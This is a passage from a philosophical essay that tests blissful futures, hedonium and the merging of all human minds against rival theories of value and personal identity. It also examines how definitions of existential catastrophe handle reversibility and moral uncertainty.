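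Attitudes may change as well. The Niskanen Center's *Choosing the Experience Machine* quotes a philosophy professor who had taught the thought experiment many times before 2021, when all but one student in a class wanted to enter the machine for life. If most people came to agree with those students, a majority of survey respondents would favour bliss, but that would not make bliss any better.

None of these studies applies to hedonium, because participants choose a life for themselves or for someone like Boris, and a universe of hedonium may contain no one like him.

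### Getting what you want

Preference theorists can respond to the experience machine by saying that most people want to live in the real world, so plugging in would frustrate their desires and make their lives go worse. In *The Experience Machine*, Bramble (2016) doubts that this response is enough. One difficulty is that some people do want to plug in, and a preference theorist has to say that the machine would be good for them.

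Wireheads are an extreme case in which preference theorists have to agree with hedonists. If all of a wirehead's desires are about how she feels, then giving her the right feelings is the same as giving her what she wants.

Whether chosen bliss is a success therefore depends on which preferences count. If we go by what people want when they choose, it is a success, because everyone in the test case chooses it. Hedonium replacement would frustrate almost everything people wanted, unless they had asked for it.

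If we count the preferences of those who live in a future, chosen bliss is again a success, but so is almost any future whose inhabitants are designed to have preferences it satisfies. An engineer could create trillions of minds whose only wish is that seven be a prime number. If every satisfied wish adds value to the world, creating these minds might do more good than creating people who want to cure diseases and often fail. Hedonium might have no value on this view, since pleasure without memory or language may come without any wishes to satisfy.

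Many preference theorists instead use idealized preferences, meaning what people would want if they were fully informed and thinking clearly. It is hard to say what full information would involve here. People who have never felt the bliss lack the most relevant fact about it, but once they have felt it, they may want it back for the same reason people want heroin back. Their testimony would then be evidence of the bliss's effect on them, not of its value. People who start from different values might also disagree however long they reflected, so idealized preferences may not give a single answer.

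### One missing ingredient

Most objective-list theorists include pleasure on their list, so they would usually give chosen bliss some credit. How much credit depends on how the goods combine. Suppose we rate three futures on four goods, scoring each good out of ten.

| Future | Pleasure | Knowledge | Friendship | Novelty | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Varied | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 32 | 4,096 |
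| Bliss with traces of the rest | 10 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 13 | 10 |
| Uniform bliss | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 |

Uniform bliss has nearly a third of the varied future's value if we add the scores, but none if we multiply them. Even the future with traces of the other goods has only about a quarter of one per cent of that value when we multiply.

If a theory adds up the value of separate goods, and each extra unit of a good adds the same value however much already exists, then on a cosmic scale the best plan is, oddly, to produce only the good that takes the fewest resources. Someone who began by valuing friendship, knowledge and pleasure equally could end up recommending hedonium, just because pleasure was the easiest to produce. To defend a varied future, an objective-list theorist has to say that each good matters less as it becomes more plentiful, or that the goods depend on each other.

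Yudkowsky defends something close to the second answer in "Value is Fragile", a 2009 essay on LessWrong. He argues that human value has several dimensions, and that for more than one of them, losing that one alone would make the future almost worthless. He wrote the essay partly for people who expected machines with quite different goals to produce an interesting future.

In one of his examples, a mind has almost all human values but lacks boredom, the desire not to do the same thing over and over. It would find the single best experience and replay it until the end of time. In another, a mind keeps the feelings that people most enjoy but loses the idea that these feelings should be about something. It feels that it has made a great discovery or helped a friend, without doing either. The first mind is very like someone in uniform bliss, and the second gives itself the kind of false experiences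 that an experience machine would provide.

A hedonist might say that boredom serves to make animals leave a bush once they have eaten the berries, and that it has no further use when there is nothing better to move on to. Someone on Yudkowsky's side could compare the blissful future to a library with a billion copies of one masterpiece, which is a terrible library however good the book is. The hedonist could reply that a spare copy is useless because nobody needs to read it, whereas somebody enjoys each moment of bliss. They disagree about whether a future's value depends only on what each moment is like for someone, or also on how the moments fit together.

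If Yudkowsky is right, both chosen bliss and hedonium are existential catastrophes, though by his argument their value is near zero rather than negative.

### Putting suffering first

Strict negative utilitarians hold that only suffering affects how good a world is. A future's value is therefore at most zero, and every future without suffering has that value. A blissful future, an empty universe and a vast, flourishing civilization are equally good if none of them contains suffering. On this view, none of them is a catastrophe, because there is no positive value to lose.

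Compared with the present, chosen bliss would be one of the greatest achievements in history by this standard, because it would end all human suffering. The usual objection to the theory is that painless extinction would count as a great achievement for the same reason.

Many people who give priority to suffering hold less extreme views, and Sotala and Gloor describe several. On one of these, happiness has value but cannot outweigh suffering as bad as torture. They quote Pearce, who writes that no amount of happiness could justify the horrors of Auschwitz. A painless future contains no suffering that bad, so someone who holds this view can put ending suffering first and still value superhuman bliss in that future as much as a classical utilitarian does.

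However, they would disagree about risk. A classical utilitarian might accept a small chance of creating vast torment in return for a large chance of creating hedonium. Someone who thinks torture can't be outweighed would refuse, even if the hedonium would be wonderful.

Prioritarians think a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is. One simple version takes the square root of each person's well-being before adding up. Raising someone from 1 to 4 then counts for as much as raising someone else from 81 to 100, because each adds one to the total. Chosen bliss does well by this standard, since it helps miserable people most. A prioritarian would see less urgency in making hedonium while anyone was still badly off.

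On the Epicurean and Buddhist view that happiness is the absence of suffering, chosen bliss is perfect for the people in it, but creating hedonium would be harmless and pointless, because beings that do not yet exist have no thirst, itches or worries to relieve.

### People who never exist

On a person-affecting view, an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for someone, so hedonium replacement loses most of its supposed gain. The people it kills lose the rest of their lives, and the pleasure that follows can't make up for this because no one would have been worse off without it. For the same reason, it makes no difference whether the galaxies are filled with hedonium or paperclips after those people die.

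Most of the supposed loss from chosen bliss disappears as well. The vast populations that might have lived around other stars will never exist, so their absence is worse for no one. If pleasure benefits people, chosen bliss benefits everyone who exists.

The verdict on hedonium also depends on how it replaces humanity. If everyone chose not to have children, lived out a full life and left machines to convert the Earth into hedonium afterwards, nobody need be worse off, so a strict person-affecting theorist would have no objection.

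Sotala and Gloor cite the philosopher Hilary Greaves on how hard it is to turn this neutrality about new lives into a consistent theory. Hedonium illustrates the difficulty. Suppose that adding a mildly happy mind would leave the world exactly as good as before, and that adding the same mind in ecstasy would too. The two worlds must then be equally good, although the mind would be much better off in one of them.

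It is also unclear how many people share the intuition behind these views. The philosopher William MacAskill cites a survey in which people were as positive about creating a happy person as they were negative about creating an unhappy one. *Critique of MacAskill's "Is It Good to Make Happy People?"* responds that this is true of only one question in the survey.

### The verdicts compared

The table covers only the two blissful cases, because judging the mergers also requires a view about whether the original people survive. The person-affecting row assumes that pleasure is good for people. Someone unsure which theory is right would also need a rule for combining the rows. Neither future falls below the zero point on any of these theories, apart from the wrong of killing people to make room for hedonium.

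| Theory | Chosen bliss | Hedonium replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Classical utilitarianism | Good, but a flawed realization if it stays on Earth | Close to the best possible future |
| Preferences at the time of choosing | Success | Failure, unless people asked for it |
| Preferences of the inhabitants | Success | Worthless if hedonium wants nothing |
| Idealized preferences | Disputed | Disputed |
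| Objective list, goods add up | Some value, with much missing | Could be the best future, if pleasure is the cheapest good |
| Objective list, goods depend on each other | Almost worthless | Almost worthless |
| Strict negative utilitarianism | As good as any future can be | The same, if nobody suffers on the way |
| Torture can't be outweighed | As for classical utilitarians | As for classical utilitarians, if nobody suffers severely on the way |
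| Prioritarianism | Good, especially for the worst off | Good, but less urgent than helping the badly off |
| Happiness as the absence of suffering | Perfect for those in it | Harmless once in place, and pointless |
| Person-affecting views | Good for everyone, with no loss to the unborn | Bad for those it kills; the pleasure counts for nothing |

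## Does merging all minds into one count as extinction, survival or something else?

By the usual definitions, a merger of all human minds would not be human extinction, provided the resulting mind was intelligent and conscious. Every person who took part might still cease to exist. Both could be true because humanity can outlive its members, as it has outlived nearly everyone who was alive in 1900. A merger would be unusual because it would leave only one successor and because it would be unclear whether anyone had died.

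### What "humanity" means

Bostrom counts all Earth-originating intelligent life as humanity because he sees no reason to suppose that species boundaries match what we have reason to value. If our descendants changed so much that they could no longer interbreed with people like us, that need not be a catastrophe and might be very desirable. He suggests that permanently ruling out such changes could itself be an existential catastrophe. If merging turned out to be the best thing humanity could do, a permanent ban on it might qualify.

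Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, also thinks we should not fixate on the human species. If we define existential catastrophe in terms of extinction, she thinks the best definition is roughly the premature extinction of "Earth-originating, intelligent, sentient life". Unlike Bostrom, she requires sentience. Bostrom would count an intelligent merged mind that felt nothing as humanity and call its future a flawed realization, but under Greaves's definition the merger would be an extinction. The merged mind in the two test cases is contented, and therefore sentient, so neither definition counts the merger as extinction.

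Ord's test is whether there are still moral agents. Convergence Analysis quotes him as saying that "humanity" should include any new kinds of moral agents we give rise to, because humans are the only beings we know of that respond to moral reasons. A merged mind could presumably respond to moral reasons too, but it would have few occasions to do so, because there would be no other people to lie to or rob. It could still be kind to animals or decide whether to create new people.

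A footnote in Greaves's paper is less favourable to mergers. She says that, a little more fundamentally, we want the long future to contain "large numbers of high-welfare entities", whereas a merger cuts the population from ten billion to one. But the footnote is about which successors could acceptably replace humans, and her interest in numbers seems to come from an interest in total welfare. In the catastrophes short of extinction that she lists, the future population generally becomes so small, or so badly off, that total welfare falls massively. Whether a merger also cuts total welfare depends on how well off the one remaining mind is and on how we count.

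### Who wakes up?

Whether the people in a merger survive is a question about identity, which can mean either being exactly alike or being one and the same. In *The unimportance of identity*, the philosopher Derek Parfit points out that two white billiard balls can be exactly alike without being the same ball. Similarly, someone may become "a different person" after getting married because their character changes, but they haven't died. People facing a merger want to know whether anyone who wakes up afterwards will be them.

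Sotala and Valpola imagine that Albert and Bob merge into "Albob". According to psychological-continuity theories, a later person is me if their memories, intentions and character descend from mine in the right way. Albob's descend from both men's, and on some versions of the theory he is both of them. But if Albert is Albob and Bob is Albob, then Albert seems to be Bob, even though they were two people before the merger.

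Other versions avoid this by requiring continuity to be one-to-one. In *Personal Identity*, Parfit (1971) sketches one on which an earlier and a later person are the same if they are psychologically continuous and nobody else alive at either time is continuous with the other one. Neither Albert nor Bob meets this condition, because they are alive at the same time and both are continuous with Albob. Sotala and Valpola say that such views might treat Albob as an entirely new person, made from two who no longer exist. On such a view, if all of humanity merged, ten billion people would stop existing, each because the others were also continuous with the merged mind.

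That is a strange reason to stop existing. Under this rule, Albert would survive if surgeons joined his brain to a blank artificial one but not if they joined it to Bob's, even though all his memories might remain in both cases. A defender could reply that Bob's past matters because it changes what Albob is like. This is a reasonable reply, but it makes survival depend on how much someone changes, which is a matter of degree, while the rule gives a yes-or-no answer.

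The philosopher Alexander Pruss (2018) considers several other verdicts on fusion. One is that a particular person survives but we can't tell which. Pruss objects that this requires a fact about identity deeper than any facts about memory, brain or body, which undermines the reasons for basing identity on those things. On two other verdicts, there was only ever one person, who was either wholly present in two places or half present in each. He objects that the number of people alive now would then depend on whether they will fuse later. If everyone were going to merge, there would already be only one person. Someone persuaded by these objections may settle for the view that fusion ends the original people and creates a new one.

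The philosopher David Lewis's account of personal identity allows everyone to survive the merger. He treated a person as a long series of momentary stages, linked by whatever matters in survival. Two such series can share stages, as two numbered roads can share a stretch of tarmac. Albert and Bob have separate stages before the merger and share every stage afterwards, so they remain two people throughout. The drawback is that this account implies ten billion people are present in a merged mind, although none of them will ever again have a thought that the others don't.

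Bostrom quotes a passage in which Parfit compares peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and one that kills everyone. Parfit thinks the difference between the two wars is much greater than the difference between peace and the smaller war, because only the larger war ends human history. If fusion ends the original persons, it would kill as many people as the larger war, but history would continue. Most of Parfit's reason for dreading the larger war would therefore not apply to fusion, though those who share it could still object to ten billion deaths.

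### Surviving to some extent

Parfit thought that asking whether fusion is death may be the wrong question. In his 1971 example, he hates red hair and always votes Labour, and he is about to fuse with someone who loves red hair and always votes Conservative. The resulting person will have what Parfit calls "q-memories" of both lives, which are like memories except that the experience may have been someone else's. Compatible tastes will coexist, so a lover of Palladio and a lover of Giotto will become someone who likes both. Opposed preferences of equal strength will cancel out, so the resulting person will be a floating voter who is indifferent to red hair.

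Parfit concludes that fusion, "while not clearly survival, is not clearly failure to survive". He compares it to treatments that change some of a person's characteristics and desires, which many people welcome and only the very self-satisfied would regard as death. He also compares it to marriage, since someone about to fuse has as much control over what the resulting person will do as someone about to marry has over what the couple will do. People who fuse can choose their partner carefully, perhaps after a "trial fusion".

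Both analogies work much better for two people than for ten billion. Suppose a coin toss determines whether each person loves or hates red hair, and the merged mind's attitude is the average. The average of *n* such attitudes typically has a strength of about 1/√*n*, so with ten billion people the merged mind would care about red hair roughly a hundred-thousandth as much as Parfit did. The same would happen to most of the opinions that distinguish one person from another. Marriage is also a poor comparison, because nobody can choose a partner who is everyone else, and each person's influence on the result would be more like a voter's in a very large election.

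Memories might survive better, since Parfit says that none of them need be lost. But if the merged mind spent a billion years recalling its former lives, with equal time for each, every person would get about five weeks. Albert might survive rather well if we measure survival by how much of him still exists, but hardly at all if we measure it by how much of the new mind is him. We don't have to choose between these measures in Parfit's two-person case, because each person contributes half of the result.

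He also didn't claim to have settled the matter. In *A Response* (1987), Parfit was replying to the philosopher Grant Gillett, who thought fusion was hard even to imagine. Parfit agreed that the case "raises many doubts" and said he had therefore given it little more than a glance. His general view rests more on teletransportation, in which a machine destroys someone's body and builds an exact replica on Mars. He holds that a person's existence over time consists only of physical and psychological connections, with no further fact about whether the replica is "really" the same person. He thinks it is rational to care about the psychological connections, all of which the replica has.

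Parfit compares questions about personal survival to asking whether a club that stopped meeting, and started again years later with the same name and rules, is the same club. Once we know who met and when, there is nothing left to find out. If he is right, someone who knows which memories and desires a merger would preserve already knows everything about who survives it. Most people can't believe this about themselves. Parfit says they think a future pain must be either theirs or someone else's. He admits that his own belief in a further fact about identity comes back whenever he forgets the arguments.

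Parfit says that surviving until tomorrow is no better than being destroyed and replicated. Someone who accepts this has less to lose in a merger, but mainly because they never had the kind of survival they thought they had. His view can therefore make merging less frightening without giving anyone a reason to want it.

### No obvious moment of death

A real merger might have no definite moment that could count as anyone's death. Sotala and Valpola think people might first acquire an "exocortex", an artificial extension that works with the brain as closely as the brain's own parts work with each other. The brain and exocortex would take at least days, and more likely months or years, to grow together. Thinking partly with an exocortex would probably not feel like anything in particular, because people don't notice where in the brain their thoughts occur. Two people whose exocortices had a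 standard interface could then link them and exchange sensations and ideas directly.

Connecting two brains directly might produce a single stream of thought, but Sotala and Valpola think exocortices could support several conscious thought processes that draw on the same memories. A society merged this way might have one memory and ten billion centres of attention. At the extreme, they suggest, minds would share nearly everything they knew and differ only in their ultimate goals. It might then make more sense to talk about the goals, and the resources devoted to each, than about the people who hold those goals. Some minds might also send a copy of themselves to merge while the original stayed separate, which would satisfy anyone who only wanted one version of themselves to remain. But if everybody did this, there would be as many separate people as before, plus the merged mind.

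A merger could also be lopsided. *When Two Become One* (2024) examines imaginary cases ranging from loosely connected pairs to fully merged minds, and lists psychological domination among the possible harms, along with loss of identity and of mental privacy. Parfit's example assumes that no one's desires get priority when they conflict. If one person's desires always prevailed, the merged mind would be that person with many extra memories, and it would be natural to say that he had survived and the others hadn't.

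### How happy is one mind?

Suppose ten billion people each have a welfare of 1, for a total of ten billion. If they merge into one subject, the total stays the same only if that subject has a welfare of ten billion. If it is merely as happy as each of them was, 99.99999999% of the welfare is lost, even though the subject feels no worse than they did. A classical utilitarian would count this as a loss on the scale of an extinction.

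A merged mind might contain more happiness than a single person. If surgeons did the reverse of merging and separated the hemispheres of every human brain, and each half became a subject as happy as the whole had been, total happiness would double. Few people would think this a good way to improve the world. One explanation is that the amount of pleasure depends on how much brain produces it, so each half of a divided brain would have only half the pleasure. By the same reasoning, fusing ten billion brains would preserve all their pleasure. However, an elephant's brain weighs more than three times as much as a human's, and people don't usually infer that elephants feel three times as much pleasure.

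The answer also depends on whether we count an experience once, or once for each subject who has it.

| The merged mind | Total, counting each experience once per subject | Total, counting each experience once |
|---|---|---|
| One person with one stream of experience at welfare 1 | 1 | 1 |
| The same stream, shared by ten billion surviving persons | 10 billion | 1 |
| One person with ten billion simultaneous streams, each at welfare 1 | 10 billion | 10 billion |
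| One person with one stream, ten billion times as good | 10 billion | 10 billion |

The first two rows describe the same mind and differ only in whether Lewis was right about how to count persons. Someone who counts by subject therefore has to accept that the value of the future changes by a factor of ten billion depending on which view of the metaphysics of persons is correct.

Counting by subject seems right in some cases of overlapping minds. Suppose you and a friend are connected so that you both feel whatever happens to one hand, and somebody hits it with a hammer. There is only one sensation, but two people are in pain, and this seems about as bad as two separate injuries. In other cases, counting by subject gives absurd results. Some philosophers think that a person minus any one cell is also a conscious subject. Each of us would then contain an enormous number of overlapping subjects,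 and larger people would contain more. Hitting a larger person's hand would therefore be worse than hitting a smaller person's, even if it hurt them equally.

We can respect both reactions by counting each experience once and noticing how much of its value comes from the rest of the mind. Krista and Tatiana Hogan, Canadian twins joined at the head, appear to share some sensations. Krista likes ketchup and Tatiana doesn't, and Tatiana has tried to scrape the taste off her own tongue while Krista was eating it. They may share the taste, but only Krista enjoys it and only Tatiana is disgusted by it. Likewise, you and your friend share a sensation in the hand but have separate fears about it, so there are two bad things to count. In a complete merger, everything is shared. This is a fairly good reason to count the second row of the table as 1 instead of ten billion, and so to think that a merged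 mind with ordinary happiness would be an enormous loss.

The reasoning is harder to accept when the experience is bad. Suppose two people need very painful operations, and a doctor offers to fuse their minds for an hour so that there is only one experience of agony instead of two. Each will remember all of it afterwards. If this halves the suffering, then fusing everyone who is in pain would greatly reduce the total amount of suffering, even though the pain would feel just as bad.

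If the original minds remain conscious inside the merged one, they might all be miserable while the whole is happy. This is hardly possible with two minds but might be with ten billion. The test cases exclude it because they contain no suffering. In a real merger, anyone who asked the merged mind how it felt would get an answer only from the whole, not from the minds inside it.

### One vote to nil

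Counting lives can also give misleading results about suffering. Sotala and Gloor's test for net suffering already gave an odd result for a contented merged mind with two miserable robots, and the merger itself can distort the count. Suppose four billion people are miserable and six billion are happy. That isn't a net suffering outcome, because most of the lives are happy. If everyone then merges into a single mildly miserable mind, about as unhappy as someone with a tedious job and a long commute, the result is a net suffering outcome because the only remaining life is miserable. Yet that mind may contain less suffering than a small group of people did before the merger.

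Counting minds can also understate suffering. A merged mind in ten billion times the agony of a torture victim would still count as only one unhappy life. The definition of a suffering risk handles this case better because it refers to the scale of severe suffering, which could be astronomical even in one mind if the suffering were intense enough or lasted long enough. For merger futures, it therefore makes sense to ask how much suffering there is and ignore the number of sufferers.

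### What one mind can't have

Even if a merged mind had a welfare of ten billion, the future might have lost something valuable. Greaves notes that a large enough loss of value other than welfare could in principle make an event an existential catastrophe. The most obvious candidates are goods that require at least two people. A merged mind could remember past love affairs but couldn't have a new one. It also couldn't make a promise to anyone, be forgiven, or find out that a stranger liked the same obscure book.

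Some disagreement might survive a merger. Sotala and Valpola imagine two minds that merge because both want to promote communism, then discover after further study that one favours Leninism and the other Maoism. They might wish to split. Individual people also have conflicting desires, so a merged mind could argue with itself. But internal doubt is less useful than a critic who has made different mistakes. If three judges are each right 80% of the time, and their errors are independent, a majority of them will be right about 90% of the time. A merged mind would have all of their evidence, which might make it wiser than any vote, but nobody else would be there to notice its errors.

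Separateness also matters to how we may treat people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Identity and Ethics* explains that many of us accept maximization within one life but not across several. I may accept a painful operation now for the sake of my later health, but it is much harder to justify operating on me for the sake of yours. The objection that utilitarianism ignores this difference would no longer apply after a merger, because every sacrifice would be the merged mind's own. Exploitation would also be impossible, but this is a weak argument for merging, because the same would be true if only one human survived a plague, and nobody would call that progress towards justice.

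The merger looks more mixed if we adopt Robert Adams's idea of humanity's future as a network of shared projects. Some of the projects in the passage that Bostrom quotes, such as science and philosophy, could continue in one mind. The hope for a juster and more peaceful society would be fulfilled only in the sense that injustice and conflict would end along with society itself. Adams also includes cultural traditions "in all their accidental historic and ethnic diversity", and a merged mind would know every language but have nobody to speak them to. The merger would do the most damage to what he describes as our interest in our children and grandchildren, and the hope that they will have the same interest in theirs. Bostrom suggests separately that we may have a duty to pass on what our ancestors left us. A merged mind might preserve that inheritance better than any library could, but it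 would have nobody to pass it on to.

Adams cares about the course of history as well as its outcome, so he could distinguish a willing merger from a forced one even if both produced the same mind. A merger that people had discussed for centuries and gradually chosen could be a late stage of the shared project, whereas a tyrant who suddenly imposed one would have stopped the project.

### By choice and by force

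Consent matters even more if we can't tell whether fusion is death. If there is a 10% chance that it is, merging everyone has an expected death toll of a billion. In the willing merger, people take this risk with their own lives, as volunteers for dangerous expeditions do, while the forced merger imposes it on them. Those who are sure that fusion isn't death can still condemn the forced merger, because forced marriage is wrong even when it kills no one, and a merger would change people far more than a marriage does.

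Asking people who had already merged would not settle the question. Sotala and Valpola say that Albob, the fusion of Albert and Bob, may well feel like both of them whichever theory is correct, since he remembers doing what each of them did. He would tell his worried friends that he had survived twice over. But if fusion had killed Albert and Bob, a new person with their memories would say the same thing. A trial fusion could show people whether their characters were compatible, but for the same reason it could not show whether they would survive.

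It would also be difficult to hold anyone responsible for a forced merger. The merged mind would include the tyrant and all his victims, and it would remember both giving the order and trying to run away. Punishing it would mean punishing the victims. Parfit discusses a similar problem in which a court convicts a replica of a crime that the original man committed. The replica protests that he didn't exist at the time, and most of us would side with him. Parfit thinks that if we gave up our belief in a deeper fact of identity, we might have to conclude that nobody ever deserves punishment for anything, but the objection to punishing the merged mind doesn't depend on that conclusion.

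There is a serious case for merging minds. Loneliness, war and betrayal have caused a great deal of misery, and all three require separate minds. A merged mind would also understand what it was like to be each of its former members, which conversation has never achieved. *In Defence of the Hivemind Society* bases part of its argument on "axiological openness", roughly a willingness to consider that our present values may not be final. This is a fair challenge to anyone who rejects merging because losing oneself would be horrible, since people who had grown up with less separate minds might find our isolation horrible. But openness is a reason to keep several possibilities available, and an irreversible merger of everyone would rule out all the others.

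Much of the objection also concerns the last step, from two minds to one. A merger could stop before then. If ten billion people became a thousand minds, each formed from ten million people, there could still be friendship, criticism, rival schools of philosophy and perhaps children. Each mind would already have many of the gains in knowledge and trust. Merging the last two minds would add comparatively little to those gains, but it would remove every good that requires more than one mind.

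## How much value must be lost, and by whose standard?

Locking in the same blissful future could be an existential catastrophe or an improvement, depending on how large a loss counts as a catastrophe and what the future is compared with. Most people aren't sure which theory of value is right, but even those who are have to make both decisions.

### What humanity could have and what it can expect

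Bostrom and Ord both define an existential catastrophe by the loss of humanity's potential. Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2015), in *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*, point out that potential is a matter of degree. In one of their examples, a totalitarian regime takes over the world and leaves humanity only a slight chance of escaping. If we don't count this as an existential catastrophe, we leave out the kind of event we want to prevent. But if we do and humanity later escapes, we have to admit that the loss we called permanent was temporary.

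"Existential Risk and Existential Hope: Definitions" proposes defining an existential catastrophe as an event that causes the loss of a large fraction of expected value, which is the average value of all possible futures, weighted by their probability. "Value" here means whatever we care about.

Greaves discusses a similar dictatorship with a "narrow escape hatch", a chance of about 1% that someone overthrows it. If potential means the value of the best future that is still possible, the dictatorship hasn't reduced it, because that future could still happen. Hardly anything would reduce potential in this sense. Greaves notes that even after extinction, a freak quantum fluctuation could in principle restore humanity down to the last atom.

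Ord has also considered measuring potential by how well we could expect things to go if humanity followed the best possible course. Greaves thinks this would exclude many of the scenarios that worry people most, since a lasting dictatorship is alarming because we don't expect humanity to follow the best course under it. She concludes that a workable notion of potential amounts to expected value.

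### Bliss with an unlocked door

The four test cases are irreversible, but suppose everyone in bliss had a button that ended the bliss. If potential means the best future still possible, humanity would keep all of its potential for as long as the button worked. The same is true if we assume humanity will do whatever is best, since it would press the button if that were best.

Under the expected-value definition, the button's importance depends on how likely people are to press it. Suppose bliss is worth 5 on a scale where extinction is worth 0 and the best future is worth 100. If there is a 1% chance that people soon leave and build the best future, the expected value is 0.99 × 5 + 0.01 × 100, or 5.95, only slightly more than the 5 it would be without the button.

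The subjects of a dictatorship would take any opportunity to escape, so their chance of escape depends on how well the dictator can stop them. In a future of bliss, it depends on whether people want to leave. If nobody does, escape may be less likely than under a dictatorship, even if nothing prevents people from leaving.

Repeated chances to leave would help. Suppose the machinery wakes everyone once every ten years, and each time there is a 1% probability that they decide to stay awake. The probability that they will have left is about 63% after 1,000 years and more than 99.99% after 10,000. If they survived that long, they would have lost very little by Bostrom's measure, under which a delay of even several million years is brief. But the probability of leaving might shrink each time, as people forgot what they were missing.

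*Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), a paper from the research group Forethought, defines lock-in as entering, or being drawn towards, a state that civilization is "extremely unlikely to ever leave". This definition allows for the possibility of escape but doesn't specify how unlikely escape must be. The forum writer Arepo (2022), in *Longtermist (especially x-risk) terminology has biasing assumptions*, points out that we can't confidently estimate even our present chance of early extinction. If "unrecoverable" just means that success is improbable, we might already be in an unrecoverable state.

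Someone might also remove the button later. In the totalitarian example, Cotton-Barratt and Ord count two existential catastrophes if the hope of escape disappears after the takeover. Humanity loses most of the expected value when the regime takes control, and most of what remains when escape becomes impossible. With bliss, the second loss could be fairly small because the bliss still has value. Removing the button would reduce the expected value from 5.95 to 5, a loss of 16%.

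Or perhaps the button never worked, and nobody finds out for fifty years. Greaves considers a dictatorship that is permanent from the start, although only its inner circle knows this. When everyone else finds out, their estimate of the future's value drops sharply, but the discovery hasn't made the future any worse. She therefore prefers to ask what an event would bring about (which decision theorists call "imaging") rather than what it would be evidence of ("conditioning"). By the imaging test, the broken-button catastrophe happened when people entered the machine.

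### A terrible century

A loss can also be enormous without being permanent. Greaves imagines a powerful sadist who, in the 21st century, creates more people than we would expect to live in all the centuries after 2200, and tortures them all throughout their lives. The victims have no descendants, the sadist dies, and after 2200 everything returns to normal.

If there are enough victims, this reduces expected value by as much as extinction would, so it is an existential catastrophe by the expected-value definition. It isn't one if we require the loss to be permanent, because the future from 2200 onwards is as good as it would otherwise have been. Greaves thinks we might want to add this requirement for a practical reason. In the catastrophes people actually worry about, things stay worse for the rest of humanity's existence, and a narrower definition would direct attention to those catastrophes.

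The requirement has an odd result for reversible bliss. If everyone on Earth spent a century in bliss and then went back to work, neither that century nor the sadist's would be an existential catastrophe, although the first would be pleasant and the second might be the worst thing that ever happened. The definition of a suffering risk separates the two, because only the sadist's century contains severe suffering.

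### One future and two theories

Now suppose the bliss is irreversible and fills many galaxies. Someone has a credence, or degree of belief, of 0.4 in hedonism and 0.6 in pluralism, the view that a good future needs several different kinds of good. On the same scale as before, the bliss is worth 95 if hedonism is true and 5 if pluralism is.

```
hedonism     0.4 × 95   =   38
pluralism    0.6 ×  5   =    3
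                           ----
expected value of bliss     41
```

Compared with the best future, this bliss loses 59 points out of 100. Greaves says that "a large fraction" could reasonably mean 90% or 50%, and that some vagueness is appropriate because the concept is vague. This bliss is therefore an existential catastrophe by the 50% threshold but not by the 90% one.

The expected-value definition compares bliss with what humanity could expect beforehand. If that was 30, perhaps because there was a 30% chance of the best future and a 70% chance of extinction, locking in bliss raises the expected value by 11 points. Cotton-Barratt and Ord note that Bostrom's definition, by contrast, compares us with the most optimistic potential we could reach, so failing to achieve something wonderful is itself a catastrophe. They use the term "existential eucatastrophe" for an event that leaves much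 more expected value than before, as the origin of life probably did.

How we classify the bliss therefore depends on how good humanity's prospects were to begin with.

| Expected value beforehand | Change when bliss is locked in | Classification |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | Gain of 31 | Existential eucatastrophe |
| 30 | Gain of 11 | Improvement |
| 60 | Loss of 19, or 32% | Loss, but not an existential catastrophe |
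| 90 | Loss of 49, or 54% | Existential catastrophe by the 50% threshold, but not by the 90% one |

Under the 90% threshold, bliss worth 41 could never be an existential catastrophe, because the expected value beforehand would have to exceed 410 and the scale stops at 100.

Bliss looks better when humanity's prospects are worse because it is being compared with a worse alternative. A society with an expected value of 30 should not necessarily choose bliss, though, because a third option may be better than both bliss and its current prospects.

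The average also hides how much the two theories disagree, since neither implies a modest improvement. Suppose the expected value beforehand was 30 on both theories. A hedonist would think that locking in bliss had more than tripled it, making the event an existential eucatastrophe, whereas a pluralist would think that 25 of the 30 points had been lost, an 83% loss that counts as an existential catastrophe by the lower threshold.

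It might therefore be more informative to say there is a 60% chance that the bliss is an existential catastrophe. Greaves treats the escape-hatch dictatorship similarly when she considers defining catastrophes by how things actually turn out. By that definition, the takeover has about a 99% chance of being one. But we might eventually see the dictatorship fall, whereas it is hard to imagine an event that would show whether hedonism is true.

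### A shared scale

Averaging the two scores assumes that a point of value means the same thing in both theories. We ensured this by scoring extinction 0 and the best future 100 in each. *Beyond Existential Risk* calls this kind of method "best-zero" and lists several others. There is no consensus about which is right, or about whether such comparisons are meaningful.

Another method, "range", rescales the theories so that the distance between the best possible future and the worst is the same for each. Suppose the hedonist gives the worst future −100 and the pluralist gives it −900. The hedonist's scores then span 200 points and the pluralist's span 1,000, so we divide the pluralist's scores by five. The pluralist then gives the best future 20 and bliss 1.

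| | Best-zero | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Average score for bliss | 41 | 38.6 |
| Average score for each theory's best future | 100 | 52 |
| Share lost | 59% | 26% |

Nobody has changed their mind about bliss, but it is no longer an existential catastrophe by the 50% threshold.

Even with the original scores, there may be no future worth 100 by both standards, since the hedonist's favourite may be hedonium and the pluralist's a varied civilization. Suppose the varied civilization is worth 100 to the pluralist and 60 to the hedonist. Its expected value is then 84, so choosing bliss instead would lose 43 points, rather than the 59 it would lose compared with a future worth 100.

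Strict suffering-focused views don't fit on the scale. A strict negative utilitarian gives extinction, painless bliss and the best possible future the same score of 0, so no rescaling can put the best future 100 points above extinction. We could instead match the theories at the bottom of the scale, by giving the worst future the same score under each. We could then include negative utilitarianism in the average, but a negative utilitarian would still see no loss of value in painless bliss.

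These views also cause trouble for Greaves's formula. She calls an event an existential catastrophe if the loss of expected value is greater than a large fraction of what we would lose if humanity went extinct immediately and painlessly. For a negative utilitarian who expects more suffering, immediate extinction would be a gain, so the amount we would lose is negative, for example −10. Making a cup of tea loses 0, which is greater than 90% of −10, or −9, so the formula, read literally, counts it as an existential catastrophe.

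Greaves avoids this result by assuming that early extinction would be enormously bad. She says that people who disagree would need a different benchmark, but doesn't say what it should be. She expects they would still find the concept of existential catastrophe useful, since they would probably want it to cover a permanent totalitarian takeover.

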